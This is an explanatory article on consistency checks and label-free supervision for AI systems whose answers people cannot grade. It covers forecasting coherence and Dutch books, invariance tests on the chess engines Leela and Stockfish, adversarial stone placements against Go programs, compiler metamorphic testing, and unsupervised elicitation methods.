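# Consistency checks and label-free supervision of superhuman models

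## Judging answers when there is no answer key

A consistency check tests an AI system by comparing several of its answers with each other instead of with correct answers. If a weather program gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of a dry day, at least one figure must be wrong, and we can tell without waiting to see whether it rains. Researchers use these checks on systems whose answers people cannot grade. Some have also used the consistency of a model's answers as a signal for training it. Label-free supervision means evaluating or training a model with signals from its own outputs, without correct answers.

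The ground truth for a question is its correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A label records the right answer or judgment for an example, such as "spam" for an email. Much of machine learning depends on labels, but for some tasks a program can easily check answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists short-form mathematics, executable code and constraint-based puzzles among these tasks. Open-ended writing often has neither a single right answer nor a rule for checking one, so evaluators rely on human preferences or on models that imitate them.

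### Why the correct answer can be missing

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) studies tasks where the correct answer is unavailable, not just expensive to obtain. The tasks are chess, forecasting and legal decisions, and the answer is unavailable for a different reason in each.

A superhuman model does a task better than the best people, so people cannot reliably grade its individual answers. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any human. People can count a program's wins, but they cannot reliably tell whether a particular move was a mistake.

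The answer to a forecasting question is known only later. Evaluators can avoid the wait by asking about past events, but Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that this is risky when nobody knows exactly what a model's training data contained. The method also fails for new kinds of question, as questions about pandemics would have been before 2020.

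Legal decisions can be hard to judge because a court that jails a suspect to prevent a new crime will never learn whether the suspect would have committed it. People also disagree about what the right decision was, especially when fairness matters as well as accuracy.

Until recently, the best examples of AI systems outperforming the people who grade them came from games, but theoretical physics now has one too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with a final answer that the contributor had worked out and that, as far as the team knew, nobody could look up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write its own scripts, initially scored near 90%, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling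 with the AI revolution*. When the team showed the model the human solutions and asked it to find its mistakes, it replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The contributors rechecked and corrected their work, which raised the model's score to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that one of the faulty solutions was his.

The physicists could still follow the correction once they saw it, but markers who could not would have left the wrong marks in place. The re-examination Chandra and colleagues describe also covered only answers that disagreed with the key, so if the model and an expert had made the same mistake, it would have been marked correct.

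Faulty answer keys are common in this field. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six widely used physics tests. On the three that drew their questions from public sources, the auditors examined 152 cases that the original grading had counted as failures and traced 148 to the question, the answer key or the grading program, and four to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, though the second figure covers only 116 of the original 202 questions because the team had removed the flawed ones.

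Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the TheoPhysEval project, told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version. People can keep asking models about open research, he said, "but that's not an evaluation." *OpenProblemBench* (2026) nevertheless attempts one, using 82 unresolved questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, with AI models as the judges. According to its conclusion, the judges may share errors, so their agreement alone does not give a false positive or false negative rate.

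### What a consistency check establishes

Fluri and colleagues define the check in general terms. Let f be a model that turns an input x into an output f(x), and let y be the correct answer for x, which nobody knows. A consistency rule pairs a relation P among inputs with a relation Q among answers. The pair must be such that whenever P holds among some inputs x₁, …, xₙ, Q has to hold among their correct answers y₁, …, yₙ. The model is consistent with respect to the rule if, for all inputs,

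P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Suppose the model breaks the rule, so that P holds among the inputs but Q fails among the outputs. If every output were correct, each f(xᵢ) would equal yᵢ and Q would hold. At least one output is therefore wrong, but we cannot tell which from this argument alone.

To use such a rule, a person has to verify that P holds among the inputs and that this guarantees that Q holds among the correct answers. Neither step requires knowing any of the correct answers, so the method can work on tasks beyond human ability.

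Their illustration dates from 2023, three years before the football tournament it concerns. Take the questions "Will Argentina win the 2026 World Cup?" and "Will Argentina survive the group stage?", the group stage being the opening round that eliminates the weakest teams. The relation P is that the event in one question cannot happen without the event in the other. The relation Q is that the probability of winning is no higher than the probability of surviving. To see why, split the ways of surviving the group stage in two:

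Pr(survive) = Pr(win) + Pr(survive but not win).

The last term cannot be negative, so a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40%, the chance that Argentina gets through and then loses would have to be minus 10%. The check doesn't show whether the 50% is too high, the 40% is too low, or both. Someone who follows football would probably suspect the 50%, but only because they know about football.

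It is not obvious what makes a forecast correct, since a forecast is a probability but the event either happens or does not. Paleka and colleagues require a rule to hold for every possible set of outcomes and for the probabilities of an ideal forecaster who accounts properly for chance. The World Cup rule meets both requirements. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, Argentina can win and survive (1, 1), survive without winning (0, 1) or do neither (0, 0), and the first number never exceeds the second.

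Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the World Cup rule, for example. A single counterexample proves that a model sometimes breaks a rule, but for most rules it is hard to prove that a model never does. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will miss some errors as a result. Two simple examples are invariance, where inputs with the same meaning should get the same answer, and monotonicity, where predictions of the 100-metre world record should never get slower in later years.

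### How models learn and how researchers score them

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. The result is called a base model, or pretrained model. It continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually with labels. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

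Models trained on human labels inherit the labelers' limits. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) notes that a model that learns by imitation may copy human errors, and one that learns from ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

To test whether a method works without labels, researchers run it on a task with known answers, hide those answers from the method, and use them afterwards to score it. These answers, called golden labels, are treated as correct in the experiment, but their reliability varies. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested its method partly on judging which of two assistant replies is more helpful and harmless, where the golden label was the majority vote of four people.

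For probability forecasts the usual score is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that scored worse than this from their analysis, because including them would have exaggerated the link between consistency and accuracy.

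### Testing, repairing and training

People use consistency for three purposes, and evidence that it serves one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

Consistency testing finds sets of answers that cannot all be right, without changing the model or its answers. It has found such sets even for chess engines that play far above human level.

Repairing inconsistent forecasts means changing them. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, one could raise the second figure, lower the first or set both to 45%. Each change restores consistency, so a repair method needs some further principle for choosing among them. Paleka and colleagues built a method that generates questions related to the original and adjusts the forecasts to make them more consistent with each other.

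Consistency training changes a model or adds a part to it, and so affects answers to questions that nobody has checked. This kind of training predates concern about superhuman systems. Fluri and colleagues note that many learning algorithms already reward a model for giving the same output on altered versions of an input, typically where labels are expensive. The 2026 paper *Revealed Rationality* uses coherence both to evaluate models without labels and as a penalty during training.

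Coherence here means how well a set of answers or probabilities fits together, whether judged by logic, by the rules of probability, or by how well each answer can be predicted from the rest.

### Four views of what coherence is worth

Fluri and colleagues argue that even when people cannot tell whether a superhuman model's decisions are correct, they can still find mistakes by checking whether the decisions are consistent with rules they understand. They contrast their goal of finding confidently incorrect answers with research that tries to extract answers people can trust.

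Paleka and colleagues treat a forecaster's consistency as evidence of correctness. They found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, and they proposed using consistency as instant feedback on questions that will not resolve for years. They call it a hypothesis that this pattern will hold for smarter forecasters and longer horizons.

A more ambitious proposal is to replace human labels with coherence in training. Burns and colleagues start from the idea that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features inside a language model are likely to share, so an outside source of ground truth might be unnecessary. Wen and colleagues argue that base models already have rich representations of concepts such as mathematical correctness and helpfulness, so developers only need to draw them out. Their method for this unsupervised elicitation, Internal Coherence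 Maximization, searches for labels that fit together according to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of such methods that defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that unsupervised methods for finding what a language model knows "seem to discover whatever feature of the activations is most prominent". Activations are the numbers inside a network as it processes text. The most prominent, or salient, feature may be truth, or it may be the opinion of a character in the prompt. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, add that the usual test datasets are easier than real tasks because truth is the most salient feature, right and wrong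 examples come in equal numbers, and every question has an answer the model can reach.

The four groups overlap, and they disagree over particular questions. Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr worked on both the 2023 paper about exposing errors and the 2024 paper about forecasting, and Fabien Roger of Anthropic co-wrote both Wen and colleagues' paper and Canavan and colleagues' criticism.

Researchers disagree about whether coherence is evidence of truth, since a false story can also be coherent. They also disagree about the empirical question of how closely consistency tracks accuracy on tasks where they can measure both, and whether that relation holds on tasks where they cannot. A third disagreement is about which concept a label-free method elicits when several would make the answers consistent. Wen and colleagues accept that their method cannot elicit a concept that is not salient to the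 model, so this disagreement is largely about how often truth is the salient concept. Finally, researchers disagree about what happens when a model is trained to be coherent. For instance, giving every example the same label can score well on mutual predictability, and Wen and colleagues added logical rules to their method to prevent this.

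## Inconsistency as proof of error in software and game engines

Software engineers had to test programs without an answer key long before superhuman models existed. They call whatever determines whether a program's output is correct a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the right output may be unknown, ambiguous or impractical to obtain. In route planning, for example, anyone can confirm that every road on a proposed route exists, but confirming that no shorter route exists requires searching the whole map again.

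### Testing programs without an oracle

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking a program by running it again on a related input. On a map without one-way streets, the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x. If the shortest route passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must also add up to the total. Their example program had a mistake in one line and returned a distance of 34 from c to a. On a large map, nobody could have said whether 34 was right. Running the program from a to c, and then on the legs c to b and b to a, exposed the mistake.

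The usual textbook example is the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(180° − x). A tester can know that the sines of 37° and 143° are equal without knowing their value. A program that returns 0.602 for one angle and 0.620 for the other has made at least one mistake. Here, P in the previous section's rule holds when two angles add up to 180°, and Q holds when the two outputs are equal.

Chen and colleagues wanted testers to learn more from tests that a program had passed. One of their faulty programs looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place, so it should find 18 in fifth place and 40 in seventh. Instead it reports that neither is in the list, because it skips an entry each time it moves into the upper half.

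This kind of testing has found many bugs in compilers, which translate source code into instructions that a computer can run. One method, listed in *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025), is equivalence modulo inputs. Testers run a program on some input, note which lines the computer never reaches, delete some of those lines and compile the program again. The old and new versions must behave identically on that input. In eleven months, the method's inventors collected 147 confirmed bug reports for GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. Most of the bugs were wrong translations.

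Differential testing runs different programs on the same input and compares the results. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL gave randomly generated C programs to several compilers and looked for differences. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000, and another rejected the valid expression 1==1==1. A third could not compile its own header files under some randomly chosen settings.

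Two compilers can give different results for the same C program without either being wrong, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and gives no defined meaning to a program after certain operations, such as dividing by zero. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of free choice. They wrote a generator, Csmith, whose programs avoid all of them and so have only one correct result. If two compilers disagree on such a program, at least one is faulty. With three or more compilers, they assume that the minority is wrong, but they call this a heuristic.

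In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. A version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger. They also found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, though only in the parts the proof did not cover.

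### Four checks on chess engines

Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a form of metamorphic testing. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, Leela estimates the result for the player to move under best play, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). Under the rules of chess, certain pairs of positions must have the same true value.

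If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the outcome, so the evaluation should be the same before and after, allowing for the change of perspective. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, direction does not matter, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. In any position, swapping White's and Black's positions, along with the player to move, gives the same game with the colours reversed.

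The fourth check compares Leela's evaluations before and after its recommended move is played. The evaluation should barely change, since it already assumed best play. A large drop means that the move was bad or that one of the two evaluations was wrong. Small changes are unavoidable because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on, and Fluri and colleagues did not count them as failures.

For three of the checks, they used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The rotations and reflections need positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 at random, giving both players the same four pieces. For each of these positions, they recorded the largest difference in evaluation that any of seven transformations produced. Leela searched 400 nodes per position, a low setting at which they still consider its play superhuman. The table shows how often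 two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
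| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

If we ignore draws, a difference of 0.5 on this scale is 25 percentage points of winning probability. About 180 of the 200,000 pawnless boards had a larger gap. In one published example, turning or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points.

In the most damaging example, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move gives White an opportunity for checkmate. A person who could not have judged the original 68% can still see that Leela made an error, and the position after the move makes it fairly clear what the error was.

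Fluri and colleagues then tested two versions of Stockfish, an engine with a different search method. One version evaluates positions with a small neural network and the other with rules written by human experts. They gave each version enough search to play evenly with Leela in a match of at least 1,000 games, which took about 81,000 nodes for the neural version and 4.1 million for the handwritten one. Both versions failed all four checks. The neural version had gaps above 0.5 in 0.8% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the check, and the handwritten version in 0.2% to 0.4%. These rates are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish outputs a certain win when it is only very confident, which enlarges the differences. The handwritten version did worse with less search, so its lower rates probably come more from its 4.1 million nodes than from its rules.

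### Searching for large violations

Random sampling is a wasteful way to look for errors this rare. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best candidates from one round and varies them to produce the next. It needs only the engine's evaluations, with no access to its internal workings. The search went as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random pawnless boards.
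2. Score each board by the gap between Leela's evaluation of it and of the same board turned by 180°.
3. Select boards with large gaps as parents.
4. Pair the parents at random and swap pieces between them, for example the two knights on one board for the two bishops on the other.
5. Change each board slightly at random, for example by moving one piece to an empty square, changing the player to move or flipping the board.
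6. Repeat from step 2 for up to 20 generations, then start again with new boards, until Leela has analysed 50,000 positions.

They ran this three times with Leela at 1,600 search nodes and compared the results with 50,000 random boards.

| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
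| Genetic algorithm, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

The genetic algorithm found many more large gaps than random sampling, and its second run produced the only gap above 1.0. The two methods did equally well at 0.1, and random sampling did better below that. This may be partly because the genetic algorithm compared each board only with its half-turn. If the random baseline took the largest gap over all seven transformations, as the main experiment did, it had more chances to find small gaps.

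The higher rates come from boards that an algorithm evolved to cause errors. Few of these boards would come up in a game, so the rates do not mean that Leela errs more often than the first table suggests. But such boards are useful for finding out whether severe errors exist at all.

### Go boards with stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, ran a similar search on programs for Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory. They added one or two stones in places where, they argued, the stones could not matter. In one position KataGo, a leading Go program, correctly chose a move that captured a large group of white stones. With two stones added elsewhere, it instead saved four of its own stones, a mistake that amateur players could recognise.

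No rule of Go guarantees that such boards are equivalent, so Lan and colleagues checked them with a stronger player, KataGo itself with 800 simulated continuations per position. They accepted a board only if this player's estimated winning probability changed by no more than 10 percentage points. Because the stronger player might make the same mistake, they also made it consider the best move from the original board.

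Consulting the examiner was slow, and a short calculation let them avoid most of it. Write V for the examiner's estimate and v for the estimate of the program under test, and call the original board s and the altered board s′. A successful attack on the program's estimate requires that

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5.

Together these imply that |v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.4. The examiner's estimate of the original board is enough to check this condition, and this check eliminated more than 99% of the altered boards.

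Against KataGo's neural network without search, adding two stones produced a losing move in each of 19 test games. With 50 simulations per move, which Lan and colleagues regard as superhuman play, the attack still worked in 68% of the games with two stones and in 21% with one. They noticed that the programs relied too heavily on which stone was played last, and the added stones changed which one that was. Averaging the network's choice over two orderings of the recent moves cut the success rate of the one-stone attack without search from 84% to 58%.

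Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed on the remaining 10 after longer discussion. They could identify every bad move made by the bare networks, but only 70% of those that programs made with search. In the other cases, the evidence of a mistake is the examiner's opinion, which is weaker than a rule of the game.

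Hu, Cao and colleagues note in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that other researchers have trained programs that beat KataGo in whole games by provoking serious blunders. These attacks need no consistency check because the rules of Go determine who won. A defeat shows only that the losing program made a mistake somewhere in the game, whereas a consistency check on an altered board ties the error to a particular position.

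### Wrong outputs and faulty programs

Méndez and colleagues reported in 2023 that Stockfish often gave different scores to equivalent positions, and they treated the differences as faults. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced the result, looked for its cause in Stockfish's source code, and concluded that the behavior was a feature and not a bug.

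Stockfish uses what it has found so far to skip continuations that look irrelevant, a technique called alpha-beta pruning. Its early estimates are rough, so the order in which it considers moves affects what it skips and therefore the final score. Turning the board changes that order. Martin and colleagues altered Stockfish to consider matching moves in the same order on both boards. With a search of ten half-moves, this removed 95% of the discrepancies on randomly generated positions and 64% on positions from real games. With 20 half-moves, it completely removed only 10% and 5% respectively, though about half of the differences became negligible. In the deeper search, discrepancies on positions from real games were also much rarer to begin with.

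They argue against adopting the change in Stockfish because it would slow the engine without making it play better. They also interviewed four titled chess players, who all said a search of ten half-moves was too shallow for any use. Compiler developers reacted the same way when McKeeman reported bugs found with randomly generated tests, telling him "Nobody would do that."

A violated consistency check proves that the engine gave a wrong evaluation at that search setting, but not that a programmer made a mistake or that the engine would have lost the game. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, searched to 20 half-moves, Stockfish gave White a slight advantage of 0.66 pawns. After the colours were swapped, it gave the same side, now playing Black, a decisive advantage of 2.17 pawns. Those scores cannot both be right, whatever the cause. At 19 and 21 half-moves, the scores for the same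 pair of positions agreed within the study's tolerance.

Language models fail these checks far more often, though they are nowhere near superhuman at chess. In late November 2025, Hu and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate positions written out as text. Five of the six answered without a reasoning stage. When 500 boards without pawns were turned by 180°, no model's evaluation stayed within three pawns of its original evaluation for more than 10.6% of them. In 818 answers, a model rejected a turned board, claiming that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour.

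The same experiment shows that an average can mislead. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap on turned boards, about 25 pawns, mainly because it gave an ordinary score to both boards in 366 of the 500 pairs. Other models often gave no score, or one that meant a forced checkmate. The average excluded those pairs, which left only 32 for DeepSeek Chat. Hu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of all pairs that were consistent.

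### What a check can miss, and when it can mislead

A check is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and complete if it reports every error. Fluri and colleagues prefer rules without exceptions, which are sound, and the compiler testers aimed for soundness by keeping undefined behaviour out of their programs. Soundness requires care even in chess. In 223 of the 500 rotation pairs that Hu and colleagues used, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the two were not exactly equivalent. They kept such pairs only if Stockfish scored both boards within 0.8 pawns of each other. A small disagreement on those pairs therefore doesn't prove an error, although a gap of several pawns is still hard to explain without one.

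None of these checks is close to complete. Like the forecaster that always answers 50%, a program that called every chess position a draw would pass all four. The altered version of Stockfish is a more realistic example, since it became more consistent but, in its makers' view, no better at chess.

A long run of passes puts an upper bound on how common violations are likely to be. If each position has a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Leela showed no gap above 0.75 on 400,000 mirrored positions, so we can be fairly confident that such gaps affect fewer than about one in 130,000. This bound applies only to positions like those in the sample, which came from the middle of master-level games. We can infer little from it about positions that an opponent might deliberately seek out.

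Guided search helps find rare errors, but its success on chess depended on features that other tasks may lack. A chess position is easy to change a little at a time, and the engine's numerical scores show whether each change has made the inconsistency larger. Fluri and colleagues expect that stronger models may have inconsistencies so rare that only a guided search can find them, but they say it is unclear whether any search could find the important ones efficiently.

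A further problem with language is that two sentences that look equivalent may not be. For their forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each question and removed the invalid ones by hand. One of their published examples still pairs a question about at least 100 deaths in armed conflict between the United States and China with one about at least 100 "casualties". Casualties usually include the wounded, so a careful forecaster could give the second question a higher probability, and the check would count that as an error.

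They acknowledge that some of their checks may be unsound in this way. They also expect that testers of better models may have to accept looser checks to find anything, and then have people or trusted models examine each reported violation. The examiner would have to decide whether two inputs are equivalent. That is easier than judging the answers, but only while people can still understand the inputs.

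## Testing probability forecasts before the events happen

One way to judge a forecast before the event happens is to compare it with the forecast of someone better. This is getting harder for AI systems because they are catching up with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best individual forecasters are still people, since professionals took the top four places on the leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*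 describes a similar trend in the institute's own comparison of AI models with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

A question about 2040 has no outcome yet, and there may soon be no forecaster better than the system being tested, but an evaluator can still check whether the system's forecasts are consistent with each other.

### Betting against incoherent forecasts

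The usual standard for whether forecasts are consistent with one another comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 treated probabilities as betting prices. The forecaster agrees to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to its forecast probability. A Dutch book, or arbitrage, is a set of bets against the forecaster that makes a profit whatever happens.

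A bettor can make a guaranteed profit from the forecaster that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. The bettor sells the forecaster a ticket for 25 cents that pays 50 cents if Argentina wins the World Cup, and buys one from it for 20 cents that pays 50 cents if Argentina survives the group stage. This leaves the bettor 5 cents ahead. If Argentina wins, the two payouts cancel. If it survives the group stage but does not win, the bettor collects another 50 cents. If it goes out in the group stage, neither ticket pays. The bettor therefore makes at least 5 cents in every case.

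De Finetti's theorem states that a set of forecasts avoids such a sure loss if and only if it extends to a probability measure. This means one can assign a nonnegative probability to every possible combination of the events, with a total of 1, in a way that reproduces each forecast. If such an assignment exists, every bet at the forecaster's prices has an average profit of zero under it, so no combination of bets can profit in every outcome. The converse matters more for testing because it implies that if no Dutch book exists, the forecasts break no rule of probability, including rules that nobody thought to check.

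*Revealed Rationality* uses the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on that event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. Write 1ᵢ(ω) for 1 if event i happens in outcome ω and 0 if it does not. The bettor's profit in that outcome is

Π(ω) = Σᵢ bᵢ (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ).

The size of the best Dutch book is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1:

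L(p) = max over b of [min over ω of Π(ω)], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. For the two World Cup forecasts, L is 0.05. By linear programming duality, L is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, measured by the largest change to any single forecast. Here the nearest coherent forecasts put both chances at 45%, and neither moves more than 5 percentage points.

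The program can catch errors that simpler checks miss. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three teams a 50% chance of winning the same tournament, and gives every pair a 0% chance of both winning. A check on any two teams finds no error, because their chances add up to 100%, but the chances of all three add up to 150%, which is impossible.

A complete test takes more computation, because every new event can double the number of outcomes, and twenty unrelated events have more than a million combinations. *Revealed Rationality* proposes starting from a list of outcomes, such as combinations of weather in Boston and New York, and building the events from it. The paper also recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, because its forecasts in different roles need not agree. As with simpler checks, forecasts can get a perfect score and still be bad.

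### Four checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts with four rules in 2023, when the models were clearly worse forecasters than people. The negation check used 175 pairs of opposite questions, and the two probabilities in each pair must add up to 1. One pair asked whether women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 and whether they will hold half or fewer. The paraphrase check compared forecasts across several wordings of each of 104 questions.

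For monotonicity, they asked 50 questions about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. Each question asked for a value in five different years between 2025 and 2040. The last check used Bayes' rule,

Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A).

Both sides of the equation equal the probability that A and B both happen, so a forecaster that answers all four questions correctly must satisfy it. Each check had a score from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often the score was above 0.2.

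| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

On the negation check, a score above 0.2 means that the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Random variation in the models' answers explains few of the strong violations. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times instead of asking four paraphrases of it, they found fewer than a fifth as many strong violations.

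GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that more complicated checks might keep exposing errors as models improve. But violation rates are not directly comparable across checks. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 is enough to count as a strong violation, while the negation check requires a gap of 0.2.

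### A common scale for ten checks

Paleka and colleagues wanted to make different checks comparable and to generate the questions automatically. They began with 242 questions from the sites Metaculus and Manifold that had resolved between May and August 2024, and added 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. The answer to most questions based on an article is yes, because the article reports something that happened. To balance the answers, they also had the model write variants with a different country or company.

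GPT-4o then combined these questions into sets with a known logical relation, for example by writing the opposite of a question or joining two questions with "and". A model scored 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. This removed questions such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended relation. The forecaster under test then answered each question without seeing the others in its set.

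Paleka and colleagues scored the answers using the idea of a Dutch book. A bookmaker who never changed its inconsistent prices would lose without limit to anyone who kept repeating the same bets, so they imagined a market maker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the forecaster's prices.

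For a forecast a for an event and b for its opposite, the calculation is short. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p. The profit is

- 2 log p − log a − log(1 − b) if the event happens,
- 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b if it does not.

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, and it is largest when they are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

V(a, b) = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

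With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the square roots are √0.2 ≈ 0.4472 and √0.3 ≈ 0.5477, which add up to about 0.9949, so V is about 0.01. The trader gets this profit by lowering the price of the event to about 0.45 and the price of its opposite to about 0.55. These prices are coherent, and Paleka and colleagues' repair method uses them as its improved forecasts. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as a failure when V was at least 0.01, roughly the score of a forecaster whose chances for a Republican and a Democratic win in a presidential election add up to 110%.

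The logarithm makes the metric more sensitive near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its opposite also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their V is about 0.057, more than five times as large. The linear program in *Revealed Rationality* gives 0.05 for both pairs, as does any measure that depends only on the size of the gap. Which kind of measure is better depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who insures against rare disasters cares much more about the difference between 1% and 6% than about the difference between 50% and 55%.

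Their second score, the frequentist metric, starts from the fact that nobody's forecasts are perfectly steady. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports how often the event happened. For an event with probability p, this forecaster's error has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The score compares the observed inconsistency with what such errors would produce. For negation it is

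|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400, which gives a 50% forecast a standard error of 2.5 points, and counted a failure when the score exceeded 0.129. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail. They chose the 400 simulations to match the arbitrage threshold, not by measuring how much any real model's answers vary.

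The table lists all ten checks and the share of sets that failed each one under the arbitrage metric. The column for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, covers the questions from the forecasting sites. The GPT-4o column covers separate questions that resolve in or before 2028.

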